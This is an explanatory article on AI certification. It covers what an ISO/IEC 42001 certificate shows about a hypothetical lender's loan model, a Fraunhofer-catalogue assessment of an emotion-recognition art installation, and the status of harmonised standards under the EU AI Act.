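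The certificate must also name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. This matters because two companies with the same certificate can have adopted different controls. If the lender's certificate names version 4 and the lender now works under version 5, a reader can ask which controls, if any, it dropped. But the lender doesn't have to publish the statement, so the reader may not be able to find out what either version contains.

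The certification body does not guarantee the model either. It must have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note in ISO/IEC 42006, is not product liability cover. National law determines whether an applicant could claim against a certification body, and the logo on the certificate does not guarantee that someone will compensate her for a wrongful refusal.

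### Documents nobody can certify against

Nobody can certify a company against a document without requirements, because the company could never fail. This rules out certification against any technical report, or against guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005. A supplier that advertises a "certified ISO/IEC 42005 impact assessment" is using the word "certified" wrongly, even if it did good work and a consultant confirmed that it followed the guidance.

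TS 4213 and TS 42119-2 contain requirements, so a supplier can claim conformity with them and an outsider can check the claim. The claim would be that the supplier followed the required method, regardless of the results.

To get outside confirmation of its model's error rates, the lender would need a different kind of body from one that certifies management systems. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European technical report, refers to several other standards for conformity assessment bodies. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, 17020 covers inspection, 17029 covers validation and verification, and 17065 covers certifying products, processes and services.

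Product certification needs a scheme, a set of rules that specifies what assessors examine, which requirements they check it against and what methods they use. According to ISO/IEC 42006, a scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 can use an organisation's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. The lender's management audit could therefore reduce the work needed if the lender later seeks product certification.

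The draft ISO/IEC 42007 offers general guidance on designing schemes for AI systems. An association of banks, for instance, might use it to set up a scheme for loan models. A certificate under that scheme could state that loan model 3.2 stayed below a given rate of wrongful refusals on a given population, which no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can do. But the association would have to choose the rate itself, and it might choose one that its members can easily meet.

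### Assessing a system directly

The German research organisation Fraunhofer has published a catalogue for assessing an AI system itself. It works like a long questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors first judge how much risk the system poses in each dimension. They then collect technical data and documents for each criterion and use this evidence to argue that the system meets it.

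Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, applied the catalogue to the software behind RIOT, an art installation that shows a film. A webcam records the visitor's face, and how the film continues depends on whether the software classifies her expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The researchers had assessed the original software in earlier work but could not repair it because nobody maintained it any more. For the new study they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

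The rebuilt model classified about 54% of the validation images correctly, which looks acceptable for four classes. But tests found that its average confidence was only about 27%, when an even split would give each class 25%. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly it spread its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the four-class maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The model barely favoured any class for any face, and the accuracy figure in the documentation did not show this. The researchers also found no information on the race, sex or age of the people in the images, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

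They built a larger network, added a third collection of images, used software to label the apparent race, sex and age of each face, and trained the model on images altered to simulate poor light and head coverings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% (validation images) | 68.2% (test images) |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not assessed | 69.8% and 66.2% |
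| Accuracy by race | Not assessed | From about 62% (African-American) to nearly 70% (Caucasian) |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not assessed | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved model meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeds their minimum of 60%, and the improvement is probably real, although the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images.

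The verdict on fairness is hard to accept because the model is right less than half the time for people over 70, more than 22 percentage points below its accuracy for younger people. The researchers report this openly and explain that they found no more images of old people, who are not the installation's main audience. They would want the gap closed before the model was used elsewhere. These may be good reasons to tolerate the gap in an art installation, but they don't remove it, and the researchers give no numerical limit for any of the differences between groups. The labels are another weakness, since software that misjudges someone's age or race puts that person in the wrong group.

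A model can also become more confident without becoming more reliable. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. The old model's confidence was lower than its accuracy. A calibration requirement would have caught both problems, whereas a preference for high confidence favours confident models regardless of their accuracy.

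The assessment covered only two of the six dimensions. The researchers left out others with the same medium risk because they ran out of time. They also built the system, chose the tests and judged the results themselves, and they say an independent assessment would add validation. Even a perfect score would only show that the model agrees with the people who labelled the images, who could not know what the person in the picture felt.

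The study still gives a good reason to examine systems directly. A management audit could have confirmed that someone had measured the original model's accuracy, recorded it and approved it, but discovering that the model's predictions were nearly uninformative required testing the model itself.

### The position in EU law

A lender in the European Union needs to know whether any of this helps it comply with the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that assess creditworthiness among the Act's high-risk uses, so the loan model is covered. The assistant would also be covered if the lender used it in the credit decision.

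In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that once it has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the Act presumes that those who follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research centre, also describes publication there as a condition of this presumption.

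CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. A supplier can now correctly call it a European standard, but it is a common mistake to think that this creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That presumption requires citation in the Official Journal, which is separate from European adoption.

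EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard published under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it provides requirements and guidance on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that no other harmonised standard had been published under the Act by then. Anyone who relies on EN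 18286 should cite the implementing decision and check it for restrictions, because the Commission may cite only part of a standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with specified elements. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, compared these elements with ISO/IEC 42001 and found nothing in it on a strategy for legal compliance, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Article 17 also requires design controls, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires processes and controls that an organisation can select. For monitoring after a product is on the market, ISO/IEC 42001 only requires the organisation to evaluate its own performance.

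BSI earns money from certification, so it has an interest in companies needing two standards. Its comparison also slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires on incident reporting, since control A.8.5 requires an organisation to document its duties to report to interested parties, which can include authorities. BSI's main point is still right, because a lender can exclude controls and still be certified, so a legislator can hardly presume that a certified lender has met a duty the law imposes on everyone. BSI regards EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement.

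EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management, so it cannot create a presumption that the loan model is accurate enough, that its logs are adequate or that the lender has dealt with bias. Other European drafts cover those subjects. Nannini and colleagues list separate drafts on risk management; logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness; cybersecurity; dataset quality; and bias.

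ISO texts have a supporting role in this programme. The same list includes ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language processing and the second edition of ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance. It seems sensible for ISO to supply methods that work anywhere and for the European drafts to set out what EU law requires. The lender's work on TS 4213 is therefore unlikely to be wasted.

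CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry vote. In October, according to European Parliament Research, all the standards except EN 18286 were still under development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models and pointed to a code of practice instead. The supplier of the assistant's language model therefore has no harmonised standard to follow, and any claim that its model conforms to one is false.

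The committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then amended the Act. Partly because the standards were missing, duties for uses such as credit scoring were postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

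The delay gives the lender time to build its records around the final standards rather than drafts, but its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would look the same if it did nothing with that time. Applicants are worse off because they cannot rely on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, though other laws on credit and data protection still apply.

Autischer and colleagues stress that neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a completed Fraunhofer catalogue replaces the conformity assessment that the Act requires. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, so the lender may show another way that it meets the law. That will probably take more work, because the lender would have to justify its own choice of methods.

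### Six questions for the lender's certificate

In this hypothetical case, the lender received its certificate on 2 November 2026. The certificate is valid for three years and covers "the management system for the development and use of AI in consumer credit decisions". It cites version 4 of the statement of applicability and includes the required sentence about labelling. Next to the certificate on its website, the lender has written, "Our AI is independently certified as fair and trustworthy."

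| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which document? | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which concerns the organisation | Certificate |
| Whose claim? | An accredited certification body confirms that the management system conforms. The sentence about fairness is the lender's own | Certificate, accreditation body's register, website |
| What scope? | The loan model. The assistant makes no credit decisions, so it is outside | Certificate; the lender can confirm |
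| Which system version? | The certificate names none. The lender was using loan model 3.2 at the time of the audit | Lender's log |
| What was measured? | For the certificate, nothing about the model's behaviour. The lender itself measured an accuracy of 84.5% (± 1.6 points) and found that the model refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B | Lender's accuracy record |
| Against what target? | The lender's own. It wanted to refuse at most 20% of creditworthy applicants and refuses about 12%. It wanted a difference of at most two points between groups and has ten | Lender's AI objectives |

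The certificate gives a reader full answers only to the questions about the document and the scope. To answer the last three, she needs records that the lender doesn't have to publish. If the lender refuses to show them to her, she knows that it has a management system but knows very little about how it treats applicants.

The certificate can be valid even though the model exceeds the lender's limit on differences between groups. If the lender recorded the gap as a nonconformity, looked for the cause and began to fix it, the auditors may have counted that as evidence that the management system works. The certificate will also remain valid if the lender replaces version 3.2 in January, although people outside the company might not examine the new version's test record until the next surveillance audit.

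The sentence on the website must be replaced with an accurate one, such as: "An accredited body has certified our management of the loan model against ISO/IEC 42001. In our latest test, the model wrongly refused 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B. Our limit is a difference of two percentage points, and we have not yet met it."
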